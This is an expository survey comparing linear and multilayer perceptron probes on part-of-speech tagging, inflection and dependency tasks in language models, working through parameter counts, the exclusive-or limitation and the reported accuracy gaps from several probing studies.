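# Linear versus multilayer perceptron probes on linguistic tasks: the measured gaps and their causes

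## What linear and MLP probes are and how the gap between them is measured

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal vectors. The model converts each word of a sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector at each layer. The numbers aren't labeled "noun" or "verb", so researchers test for this information indirectly. If a simple classifier can predict the label from the vector alone, the vector holds information about the label. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 on word vectors that did not depend on the sentence. Later work probed the layers of translation systems and language models.

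Most probes are either linear or multilayer perceptron (MLP) probes. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. An MLP probe is a small neural network with one or two intermediate layers, which can compute more complicated functions of the same vector. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that both types were widely used and that there was little consensus on how to design a probe. MLP probes tend to score higher. The size and cause of this gap matter because a researcher who treats the extra accuracy as evidence about the language model may be crediting the model with something the probe learned from its own training data.

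### From sentence to label

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) explains one of its tasks with the sentence "Mary pushed John". To train a probe on such a sentence, a researcher runs it through the language model and keeps one vector per word from a chosen layer. In ELMo, a 2018 model that many early probing studies used, each vector has 1,024 entries. Many newer models split some words into pieces, and for these words *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses the vector of the last piece. The researcher pairs the vector for "pushed" with the label "past-tense verb", does the same for every other word in a hand-annotated corpus, and trains the probe on these pairs while the language model's weights stay frozen. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences it was not trained on.

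On a tagging task, the probe receives only the vector of one word, so any information about the context must already be in that vector. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* with "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Love" is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second, and "blind" changes from an adjective to a verb. If the vector encoded only the spelling of "blind", a probe could not tag both uses correctly.

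Belinkov represents a probe as a function *g* that maps *f*ₗ(*x*), the vector a model *f* computes for input *x* at layer *l*, to a property *z*. The probe's score depends on the model and its training data, as well as on the probe and the annotated data used to train it. Comparing a linear probe with an MLP probe means changing *g* while keeping the model and both training datasets fixed.

### The probes and their sizes

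Write *h* for the vector of one word. The linear probe computes

p = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where the matrix *A* has one row of weights for each label and *b* holds one constant for each label. The product gives every label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total, and the probe's prediction is the label with the highest probability. The definition has not changed since: *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the same weighted sum plus constant.

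MLP-1, the probe with one hidden layer, inserts an intermediate step, and MLP-2 inserts two:

p = softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂)

p = softmax(*W*₃ *g*(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂) + *b*₃)

In these formulas, *g* is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without this nonlinear function, the matrices *W*₂ and *W*₁ would multiply into a single matrix, and MLP-1 would be a linear probe.

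Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment has 1,024-entry vectors, 45 tags and, by default, 1,000 hidden units. A linear probe on these vectors needs 1,024 × 45 weights and 45 constants, or 46,125 parameters. MLP-1 needs 1,024 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 constants to reach the hidden layer, then 1,000 × 45 weights and 45 constants to reach the tags, which makes 1,070,045. That is 23 times as many. The ratio depends heavily on the hidden width, as the same arithmetic for other widths makes plain:

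| Probe | Hidden width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 46,125 |
| MLP-1 | 10 | 10,745 |
| MLP-1 | 64 | 68,525 |
| MLP-1 | 1,000 | 1,070,045 |
| MLP-2 | 1,000 in each layer | 2,071,045 |

An MLP probe can therefore be smaller than a linear one, but the usual comparison changes both nonlinearity and size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, using a small MLP with 64 hidden units. Li and Subramani call it a two-layer MLP because it has two weight matrices, but it is an MLP-1 in the naming used here. Their linear probe is a ridge regression, which fits the weights to the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. A single formula gives the solution, without step-by-step training. The probe's scores are still weighted sums of the vector's entries, so it has the same limits as the softmax version.

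### Why some labels need a hidden layer

A linear probe switches its prediction between two labels at the points where their scores are equal. Those points form a flat surface, which is a line when the vector has two entries, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane when it has 1,024. Some labels cannot be separated by any flat surface. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

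Agreement errors in English have this form. Suppose one entry of a vector, *x*₁, is 1 when the subject is plural and 0 otherwise, and another, *x*₂, is 1 when the verb has its plural form and 0 otherwise. The label to predict is "mismatch", which is true when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ.

| Example | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Mismatch? | Linear score: *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 | Score with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
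| she pushes | 0 | 0 | no | −0.5 | 0 |
| she push | 0 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| they pushes | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| they push | 1 | 1 | no | 1.5 (wrong) | 0 |

If a positive score means "mismatch", the linear rule in the table gets three of the four cases right, and no choice of weights does better. To get all four right, a rule with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and constant *c* would have to give both mismatches a positive score, so the sum of those scores, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, would have to be positive. The two correct sentences would need scores of zero or less, but their scores have the same sum, so no such rule exists.

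Two hidden units are enough to solve it. The first computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and the second computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which is zero unless both features are present. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives the last column of the table.

The example is about how a layer represents a property. A language model may itself do the work of an MLP probe's hidden layer. If an earlier layer has already computed "mismatch" and stored it in a separate entry of the vector, a linear probe needs only that entry. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) call the choice of a linear probe a structural assumption, because the probe can reach high accuracy only where the relation between vector and label is linear.

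### Four tasks, their corpora and their scores

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word its grammatical category. In "Mary pushed John", "Mary" and "John" are proper nouns and "pushed" is a past-tense verb. Dependency tasks concern the grammatical link between a word and its head, the word it depends on. Here "Mary" is the subject of "pushed" and "John" is its object. Named entity labelling gives the type of thing a name refers to, such as a person, a location or an organization. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, with Mary as the agent and John as the patient. *Asking without Telling* (2020) defines these roles as abstracting over syntactic relationships. In "John was pushed by Mary", the subject is now "John", but Mary is still the agent and John the patient.

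Studies set up the same task in different ways. Hewitt and Liang's dependency probe has to pick out each word's head from all the words in the sentence, and instead of a linear probe they use a bilinear one, which multiplies the two words' vectors through a single weight matrix. Tenney and colleagues supply both words and ask only for the type of link. Their format, edge probing, marks one or two spans of text for the probe to label. For entities, the probe is therefore given the boundaries of the name, whereas Liu and colleagues' probe must also work out where a name begins and ends, from one word's vector at a time, so scores from these two set-ups are not comparable.

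| Study | Corpora | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Tenney and colleagues | OntoNotes 5.0 for tags, entities and roles; English Web Treebank for dependencies | MLP on marked spans |
| Liu and colleagues | Penn Treebank and English Web Treebank for tags and dependencies; CoNLL 2003 for entities | Linear; also MLP-1 with 1,024 hidden units on entities and three other tasks |
| Hewitt and Liang | Penn Treebank for tags and dependencies | Linear or bilinear; MLP-1 and MLP-2 with 1,000 hidden units by default |
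| Li and Subramani | Universal Dependencies in six languages, for inflection and word identity | Linear (ridge regression); MLP-1 with 64 hidden units |

Tagging studies usually report accuracy, the share of words that receive the right label. Accuracy is a poor measure for entities because most words are not names. In a ten-word sentence with a single one-word name, a probe that marks nothing is right about nine words and has found no entities. The usual alternative is F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the true labels that the probe finds):

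F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe that marks nothing has zero recall, so its F1 score is zero. Tenney and colleagues use F1 for all their tasks, including tagging, to have a single measure.

### The accuracy gap and error reduction

The accuracy gap is the MLP probe's score minus the linear probe's score on the same data and layer, in points. Error reduction is the share of the linear probe's errors that the MLP probe removes. With both scores out of 100,

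error reduction = (MLP score − linear score) / (100 − linear score)

Applied to F1, the same formula measures the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% on part-of-speech tags and their MLP-1 reached 97.3%. The gap is 0.1 points and the error reduction about 4%. On entities, Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored 82.85 and their MLP-1 scored 87.19, for a gap of 4.34 points and an error reduction of 25%. (Each of the entity scores comes from that probe's best layer, so the two may not share a layer.)

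A one-point gain closes more of the remaining gap to a perfect score when the linear probe already does well. At 97.2%, the linear probe makes 2.8 errors per hundred words, so an MLP probe that gained one point would remove more than a third of them. At 82.85, the same gain would remove about 6% of the shortfall from 100. Comparing tasks only by the difference between the two probes' scores therefore makes nonlinearity look unimportant wherever linear probes already do well.

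Error reduction has the opposite weakness, because it magnifies small uncertainties when scores are near 100. If two scores round to 97.2 and 97.3, the unrounded difference could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.2 points, so the error reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. The formula also takes 100 as the target, but possibly no probe can reach it on a given set of vectors. Belinkov notes that some studies therefore also report an upper bound, such as human performance or the best published system for the task.

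### Two explanations of a gap

A gap may mean that the representation holds the property in a nonlinear form, as in the agreement example. Whether language models do this much is an open question. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), a study of language learners' essays, trains both linear and MLP probes for this reason. It describes one view that models encode certain features along straight directions, and another that the features lie on curved surfaces that are straight only locally.

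The other explanation is that the larger probe learned more from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a vector preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it, even one the language model never represented. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises the same concern about larger probes. The easiest thing for a probe to learn is how to recognize individual words. If "pushed" was labelled as a past-tense verb in training, a probe that recognizes the word from its vector can tag it correctly without using a representation of tense. MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units has about 27 parameters for each of the 39,832 sentences in Hewitt and Liang's training set, while the linear probe has little more than one. Linear probes can memorize too, since a single flat boundary in 1,024 dimensions can fit almost any random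 yes-or-no labelling of up to about 2,000 points.

The amount of information in the vector does not settle the question. Both probes receive the same vector, and the MLP cannot add to what the vector holds about the label. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a researcher who wants the best estimate of that information should use the most complex probe available. But a vector that identifies the word "pushed" also carries information about its usual tag, so the estimate rises under either explanation. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison in which only one of them predicts a gain.

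One such comparison gives the same MLP a bag of words, which records which words occur but not how they are arranged. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) does this for spatial relations in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In the early layers, the MLP raised the study's spatial score to as much as 0.214. The same MLP scored 0.218 on the bag of words, so the early-layer result can be explained without a nonlinear code for spatial relations. A linear probe on the bag of words scored higher than both, at 0.359. More flexible probes can thus score lower than simpler ones, and a small or negative gap may partly reflect how well the MLP trained.

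Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for memorization more directly by giving each distinct word a random label. Li and Subramani compare the two probes by selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Where the MLP has lower selectivity, they attribute this to its extra capacity fitting spurious correlations.

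## The gap on part-of-speech tags and inflection

Adding hidden layers to a probe improves part-of-speech accuracy very little. Hewitt and Liang found a gap of 0.1 points when they probed the first layer of ELMo. They measured accuracy on the Penn Treebank's development set, a separate portion used for choosing settings. They stopped training after four consecutive passes through the data failed to lower the loss on that set.

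They then repeated the comparison under two kinds of restriction. One was dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training so that a probe cannot depend too heavily on any of them. The other was a sharp cut in probe size.

| Setting | Linear | MLP-1 | MLP-2 | Accuracy gap (MLP-1) | Error reduction (MLP-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 0.4 | 14% |
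| Rank or width 10 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 0.2 | 7% |

With default settings, adding a second hidden layer does not change the score at this precision. Dropout widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 points. Rounding cannot explain that difference, since the unrounded scores would still give an error reduction of at least 10%, so the default comparison slightly understates how much an MLP can gain on these vectors. Dropout also raised MLP-1's accuracy on random word labels, from 92.8% to 93.4%, so the gain may not be linguistic.

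The smallest probes give the closest comparison of linear and nonlinear functions. To restrict the linear probe, Hewitt and Liang replaced its 45 × 1,024 weight matrix with the product of a 45 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,024 matrix. This probe reduces each vector to ten weighted sums and computes all 45 tag scores from them. An MLP-1 with ten hidden units does the same, but applies the ReLU function to the sums before computing the scores. The linear probe has 10,735 parameters and the MLP has 10,745, so they differ almost only in the nonlinearity. The gap between them is 0.2 points.

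The probe's size also has little effect on accuracy. Cutting MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to 10 removes 99% of its parameters but lowers its accuracy by only 0.1 points. (Hewitt and Liang mostly give the reduced width as 10, but one sentence of their paper gives it as 45. At that width MLP-1 would have 48,195 parameters, less than 5% of the default number.) They conclude that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, a common choice at the time, are far larger than tagging requires. The gap between the default linear and MLP probes is somewhat wider on ELMo's second layer, at 0.4 points.

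### Which words the two probes get wrong

Probes with nearly equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes with default settings. They combined the results for each type into a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the probes predicted each tag for words with a given correct tag. They describe the patterns they found in the two tables but don't give counts.

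MLP-1 was slightly better on many tags, but the largest part of its advantage came from distinguishing adjectives from nouns inside a phrase, a distinction Hewitt and Liang call quite subtle. In "rental equipment", for instance, the Treebank tags "rental" as an adjective, but the linear probe tagged it as a noun, which would make the phrase a compound like "kitchen equipment". It made the same mistake with "Kan.-based" in "Kan.-based National Pizza".

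The linear probe did better than MLP-1 on singular proper nouns. In "Environmental Systems Co.", "Cara Operations Co." and "stake in Dataproducts", MLP-1 tagged the word ending in -s as a plural proper noun. The Treebank tags all three as singular because each is part of a company's name. The linear probe made this error much less often.

Hewitt and Liang offer an untested hypothesis that the MLP detects signs that a word is plural and signs that it is a proper noun, then combines them. The linear probe would be less able to do this. If they are right, the MLP is assembling a distinction that ELMo may not itself represent, and the MLP's predictions are weaker evidence about ELMo.

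The hypothesis is incomplete as it stands, because a linear probe can also combine two cleanly stored features. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 for plural words and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for proper nouns and 0 otherwise. Let the probe give each tag one point for each feature that fits it. This rule is a weighted sum plus a constant, so a linear probe can learn it:

| Tag | Score | Points for "Systems" (plural = 1, proper = 1) |
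|---|---|---|
| Singular common noun | (1 − plural) + (1 − proper) | 0 |
| Plural common noun | plural + (1 − proper) | 1 |
| Singular proper noun | (1 − plural) + proper | 1 |
| Plural proper noun | plural + proper | 2 |

The rule tags ordinary nouns correctly and makes the same mistake as the MLP on "Systems". If ELMo stored the two features this way, the linear probe should have made that mistake too. The linear probe's higher accuracy on company names must therefore depend on some more complicated property of the vectors, which a confusion matrix cannot identify.

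The adjective errors also have more than one possible explanation. MLP-1 may have used nonlinearly encoded information about the word's role in the phrase, or it may have identified the word "rental" and assigned the tag that word usually had in training. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of errors does not separate words that appeared in the probes' training data from words that did not, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

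### Earlier comparisons

Hewitt and Liang cite two earlier papers as finding that complex and simple probes show similar trends. The trends can be similar even when the accuracy gap is large, because both probes may be more accurate on one set of vectors than on another while the MLP scores much higher on each.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained translation systems on transcripts of TED talks, froze them, and used an MLP-1 to predict tags from the encoder's vectors. They mainly compared systems that treat each word as a single unit with systems that build its vector from its characters. On hand-annotated German, accuracy was 87.68% with word-based vectors and 94.57% with character-based ones. On Arabic, it was 80.31% and 93.66%. They report in a footnote that a linear classifier showed similar trends "but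 overall lower results". They do not give its scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Investigating Language Universal and Specific Properties in Word Embeddings*, tested word vectors, which represent each word with the same 64 numbers in every sentence. They compared a linear map, fitted by least squares, with an MLP that had four hidden layers of 50, 80, 80 and 50 units. The MLP was significantly better in all languages. For lack of space, they print only the MLP's scores. On their best vectors, these range from 71.2% for Arabic to 95.9% for Russian.

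Memorization is a less likely explanation here than in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. Qian and colleagues trained on 90% of the words in each language and tested on the other 10%, so the MLP could not have succeeded by recalling the test words' tags. It must have learned something that applied to new words and that the linear map missed. But the result is weak evidence about ELMo or its successors, because the vectors were small and contained no information about the sentence, and the MLP was deeper than most later probes.

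### Is tagging too easy?

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained many more probes in *Pareto Probing* and again found little benefit from hidden layers, which they took as a criticism of the task. They predicted part-of-speech tags in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish from BERT vectors and, for English, also from vectors of the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa. For comparison, they included fastText, which builds a fixed vector for each word from fragments of its spelling, and vectors that only identify the word. For each language and type of vector, they trained 50 probes with widths between 32 and 1,024 units and between zero hidden layers, which makes a probe linear, and five.

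"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) judged each probe on its accuracy and its complexity. One of its measures of complexity is how accurately the same kind of probe can fit its training data after the labels have been shuffled. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If a task rewards complexity, the accuracy of the optimal probes should climb steeply as they get more complex. For part-of-speech tagging the curve was nearly flat, with simple probes reaching the accuracy of complex ones. In separate experiments with 100 linear probes per language and type of vector, the paper found linear probes "almost as good as MLPs". It plots these accuracies as curves and does not state the gap in percentage points.

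Pimentel and colleagues explain the flat curves by showing how accurate a tagger can be without a probe. They built a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag in the training data and gives unknown words the most common tag overall.

| Language | Accuracy of the lookup table |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 87% |
| Basque | 86% |
| English | 86% |
| Turkish | 83% |
| Marathi | 72% |

For most words, then, knowing which word it is suffices. This limits how large an accuracy gap can be. If two English probes both handle the 86% of words that the table gets right, and the MLP does one point better on the remaining 14%, its overall advantage is only 0.14 points. A gap as small as Hewitt and Liang's could therefore conceal a larger difference on the words that need context. (The two studies use different tagsets and corpora, so the 86% does not apply directly to the Penn Treebank.)

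Tagging also separated good vectors from bad ones poorly. Pimentel and colleagues summarize each curve by the area under it, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they measured the complexity of linear probes by the overall size of the weights, fastText beat BERT in Finnish (0.90 to 0.86), Turkish (0.88 to 0.84) and Basque (0.86 to 0.85). They thought it implausible that fastText, which has no access to the sentence, encoded more grammar than BERT. They concluded that tagging is a "toy" task that hides what contextual models encode, and recommended full dependency parsing instead.

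BERT may also have done poorly partly because Pimentel and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces when BERT split a word. Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, predicted inflection from two other models and found that averaging gave lower accuracy than taking the last piece, by 7.3 points in one model and 6.5 in the other. Finnish, Turkish and Basque put much of their grammar in word endings, so averaging could have weakened information that a tagger needs in those languages. Averaging would not affect the lookup results, which are the stronger evidence that the task is easy.

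### Inflection

Inflection is the change in a word's form that marks grammatical features such as number, tense, case and gender. Predicting it is a narrower task than tagging, because the word's part of speech is already given. For example, a probe might be applied only to English verbs and have to predict only their tense. Li and Subramani's 2025 study of inflection compared the two probes in newer models, including Llama 3.1.

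The broadest test on older models found practically no gap. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 tasks in 42 languages from the Universal Dependencies corpora. Each task covers one feature of one part of speech in one language, and each example is a sentence with one word marked. In "I read your letter yesterday", the task is to label "read" as past tense, which can't be determined from its spelling alone. Every task has 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples.

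Acs and colleagues probed multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model with a larger vocabulary and more training text. Their standard probe was an MLP-1 with 50 hidden units. It took a weighted sum of all the model's layers as input and learned the weights during training. They made this probe linear in two ways, by removing only the ReLU function and by removing the whole hidden layer. They also tried a wider MLP with 100 hidden units and an MLP-2.

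Averaged over the 247 tasks, every variant, including the plain linear probe, scored within 0.25 points of the standard MLP. For a task with two labels, such as singular and plural, the standard MLP has 38,552 parameters, about 25 times as many as the linear probe's 1,538. Acs and colleagues repeated each run ten times with different random starting values, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

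The design of the data may have helped close the gap. No word marked in the test set is also marked in the training set, so memorizing the label of each word doesn't directly help a probe on the test set. If the advantage of MLPs elsewhere comes from memorization, it should shrink here, as it did. But it would also shrink if these models store inflection linearly. The average could also hide tasks where one probe is clearly better and others where it is worse.

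Dang and colleagues used 43 tasks from the same collection, in 17 languages, and found a gap about nine times as large as that upper limit. They probed mT5, which splits text into word pieces, and ByT5, which splits it into bytes but has the same basic architecture and training data.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Accuracy gap | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | within 0.25 of the MLP | 90.4 | under 0.25 | under 3% |
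| XLM-RoBERTa | within 0.25 of the MLP | 91.8 | under 0.25 | about 3% at most |
| mT5 | 80.37 | 82.57 | 2.20 | 11% |
| ByT5 | 80.61 | 82.86 | 2.25 | 12% |

In Dang and colleagues' results, the MLP makes about a ninth fewer errors than the linear probe in both models. This poorly supports their view that there is no considerable difference between the probes and that linear ones do equally well. Qian and colleagues and Belinkov and colleagues both report that the linear probe did worse, but Dang and colleagues cite them among studies that found similar accuracy for the two probes.

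Still, the 2.2 points are not reliable evidence of nonlinear encoding. Dang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and some of their MLP scores are far below chance. On Hindi case, which has two labels, the MLP scored 13% with mT5, so reversing every prediction would have scored 87%. On Russian gender, which has three labels, it scored 8.46% with mT5 and 82.98% with ByT5. The low scores suggest a fault in the experiment, such as mismatched labels, because even if the vectors held no information about gender, the probe would guess correctly about a third of the time.

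One such failure is enough to distort the comparison, because a change from 8.46% to 82.98% on a single task moves the average over 43 tasks by 1.7 points, most of the reported 2.2-point gap. Dang and colleagues give only averages for the linear probe, so it is unclear whether the same tasks failed with both probes. If they failed only with the linear probe, the true gap is smaller than reported, and if they failed only with the MLP, it is larger.

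The two studies also used different layers. Dang and colleagues took their vectors from the last layer, while in Acs and colleagues' study each probe learned its own mixture of layers. Learning the mixture may help a linear probe more than an MLP if some layers encode inflection more linearly than others.

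## The gap on syntactic dependencies

MLP probes have a much larger advantage on dependencies than on part-of-speech tags when they must find which words are linked. With default settings, Hewitt and Liang measured a gap of 3.3 points between MLP-1 and a bilinear probe on dependencies, compared with 0.1 points on tags. The gap depends on the task's setup, because a purely linear probe cannot solve some versions at all.

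In "Mary pushed the old cart", "pushed" is the root, the one word that depends on no other. "Mary" and "cart" depend on "pushed", while "the" and "old" depend on "cart". Linguists call each of these links an arc. Researchers have built at least four tasks from such structures:

| Task | What the probe receives | What it predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head selection | A word and every candidate in the sentence | The word's head | "old" depends on "cart" |
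| Arc labeling | A word and its head | The type of link | "Mary" is the subject of "pushed" |
| Arc existence | Any two words | Whether an arc joins them | No arc joins "Mary" and "cart" |
| Full parsing | The whole sentence | A tree that connects all the words | The four arcs above |

Hewitt and Liang's task is head selection. They score the predicted head of each word separately, so the predicted arcs do not have to form a tree, and they exclude the root from scoring.

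### Why a weighted sum cannot choose heads

Suppose a linear probe receives the vectors of a word *i* and a candidate head *j*, placed end to end. Its score for the pair is

s(*i*, *j*) = *u*·*h*ᵢ + *v*·*h*ⱼ + *c*

where *u* and *v* are lists of weights, *c* is a constant and the dot stands for a weighted sum. To find the head of "old", the probe compares the scores of all the candidates. The terms *u*·*h*ᵢ and *c* are the same for every candidate, so only *v*·*h*ⱼ affects the ranking. That term does not depend on *i*, which means that the same candidate wins for every word in the sentence.

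The probe is right only about "Mary" and "cart" if the winner is "pushed", and only about "the" and "old" if the winner is "cart". No choice of weights gets more than half of this sentence right.

A linear probe has the same problem when predicting whether an arc exists. The scores of the two true arcs, "Mary" to "pushed" and "old" to "cart", have the same sum as the scores of two false arcs, "Mary" to "cart" and "old" to "pushed", because both sums contain the same terms. If the probe gives both true arcs a positive score, it must therefore give at least one false arc a positive score too, as in the agreement example.

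A bilinear probe avoids the problem by multiplying the two vectors through a weight matrix *A*:

s(*i*, *j*) = *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ + *b*

The product *Ah*ᵢ contains the weights for scoring candidate heads. These weights depend on the word *i*, so the probe can score nouns higher as heads for "old" and verbs higher as heads for "Mary". If either vector is held fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the other vector's entries plus a constant, which makes the bilinear probe the natural counterpart of a linear probe for word pairs.

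The MLP probes take the two vectors end to end, written [*h*ⱼ; *h*ᵢ], and pass them through one or two hidden layers:

s(*i*, *j*) = *W*₂ *g*(*W*₁[*h*ⱼ; *h*ᵢ] + *b*₁) + *b*₂

s(*i*, *j*) = *W*₃ *g*(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁[*h*ⱼ; *h*ᵢ] + *b*₁) + *b*₂) + *b*₃

*g* is again the ReLU function, which lets the two words interact because the contribution from *h*ᵢ can determine whether a hidden unit responds to the candidate or stays at zero. Each of the three probes then applies softmax to all the candidates' scores.

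The MLP probe here is about twice as large as the linear probe, compared with 23 times for tagging. For 1,024-entry vectors, *A* has 1,048,576 weights, and an MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units has 2,050,001 parameters.

### Head selection on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared the probes on ELMo's first layer under three settings: the defaults, a dropout of 0.4, and a configuration hand-picked for each probe that kept accuracy high on the real task and low on a control task with random labels.

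| Setting | Bilinear | MLP-1 | MLP-2 | Gap and error reduction (MLP-1) | Gap and error reduction (MLP-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 89.0 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 3.3 (30%) | 4.9 (45%) |
| Dropout of 0.4 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 3.4 (35%) | 4.3 (45%) |
| Tuned for selectivity | 91.0 | 90.5 | 92.8 | −0.5 (−6%) | 1.8 (20%) |

With default settings, MLP-1 makes almost a third fewer errors than the bilinear probe on syntactic dependencies, whereas on tagging it makes about 4% fewer than the linear probe. A second hidden layer also helps on dependencies, but not on tagging.

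Tuning puts the bilinear probe ahead of MLP-1. The bilinear probe gains 2.0 points from its default score, while MLP-1 loses 1.8. Both tuned probes use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but MLP-1's is ten times as strong (0.1 against 0.01). The tuned scores therefore compare probes under different restrictions, which were chosen partly to limit memorization.

The reversal is also small enough to be noise. In a separate comparison of ELMo's layers, Hewitt and Liang report 89.7 for the bilinear probe and 92.5 for MLP-1 on the same layer with default settings, while their main results give 89.0 and 92.3. They do not explain the discrepancy. The bilinear probe's two scores differ by 0.7 points, which is more than the half point by which the tuned bilinear probe leads.

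MLP-2's advantage is more secure. After tuning, it still leads the bilinear probe by 1.8 points with only 50 units in each hidden layer. At that width it has 105,051 parameters, about a tenth of the number in a full bilinear matrix, so its lead cannot come from having more parameters. (The paper's text gives a different tuned configuration for MLP-2, weight decay of 0.1. The caption to the results gives the width of 50.)

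When each probe uses whichever of the three settings gives it the highest accuracy, the bilinear probe reaches 91.0, MLP-1 reaches 93.8 (2.8 points higher) and MLP-2 reaches 94.7 (3.7 points higher). Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees. Their statement that MLPs remain the most accurate probes after tuning is true only of MLP-2, and the tuned MLP-2 was still good at learning random labels.

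The amount of training data also matters more for heads than for tags. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, tagging accuracy did not fall much, but dependency accuracy fell substantially. The probes may therefore have learned more of the dependency task from the labelled sentences.

### Labeling an arc compared with finding it

Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to label dependency arcs and to do dependency parsing, using the same five languages as in their tagging experiments. Linear probes were almost as good as MLPs at labeling but could not match them at parsing.

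Labeling suits a linear probe because each word can contribute evidence separately. A probe with separate weights for each label can recognize "the" as a determiner from the vector of "the" alone. It can also label "Mary" as a subject if the word's ELMo or BERT vector already encodes that role. The probe does not have to find the word that "Mary" depends on, because the researcher supplies it.

What Pimentel and colleagues call full parsing is closer to head selection. Their parser passes the sentence's vectors through two MLPs, one for words as heads and one for words as dependents. It then scores each pair with a matrix *W*:

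*l*ᵢⱼ = MLP_head(*h*ᵢ)ᵀ *W* MLP_dep(*h*ⱼ)

Here *i* is the candidate head and *j* the dependent. Each word takes the head with the highest probability, and these choices need not form a tree. If both MLPs have no hidden layers, they return the vectors unchanged and the formula becomes Hewitt and Liang's bilinear score without its constant. The parsing result therefore supports their finding on a different model and in several languages.

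As with tagging, Pimentel and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them, but they do list the areas under the curves, which are high when simple probes already do well. These areas use the shuffled-label measure of complexity:

| Language | Lookup accuracy for labels | BERT: labeling | BERT: parsing | fastText: labeling | fastText: parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 67% | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
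| English | 68% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 63% | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Marathi | 62% | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 58% | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

For BERT, the area falls by 0.21 to 0.27 when the task changes from labeling to parsing. The area can fall because probes need more capacity to do well or because even the best probes do worse, so the drop does not directly measure the accuracy gap.

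The lookup table for labels works like the one for tags, but it looks up pairs of words and falls back on single words when a pair is new. It scores lower than the tag table in every language, so an MLP has more room to help with labeling than with tagging. Linear and MLP probes therefore don't score almost equally on labels just because the task is easy.

In most of the languages, BERT's lead over fastText is also larger on parsing than on labeling. In Finnish, it grows from 0.02 on labeling to 0.13 on parsing. But the lead barely changes in Turkish, and in Marathi fastText is slightly ahead on parsing.

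Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* that hidden layers gave a large benefit even on labeling. They inserted a two-layer MLP between a frozen model and the classifier that predicts the label. They tested BERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B on the English Web Treebank and repeated each experiment five times.

| Model | Without the MLP | With the MLP | Gap | Error reduction |
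|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.51 | 66.62 | 9.11 | 21% |
| T5-base | 50.67 | 61.73 | 11.06 | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.81 | 64.29 | 5.48 | 13% |

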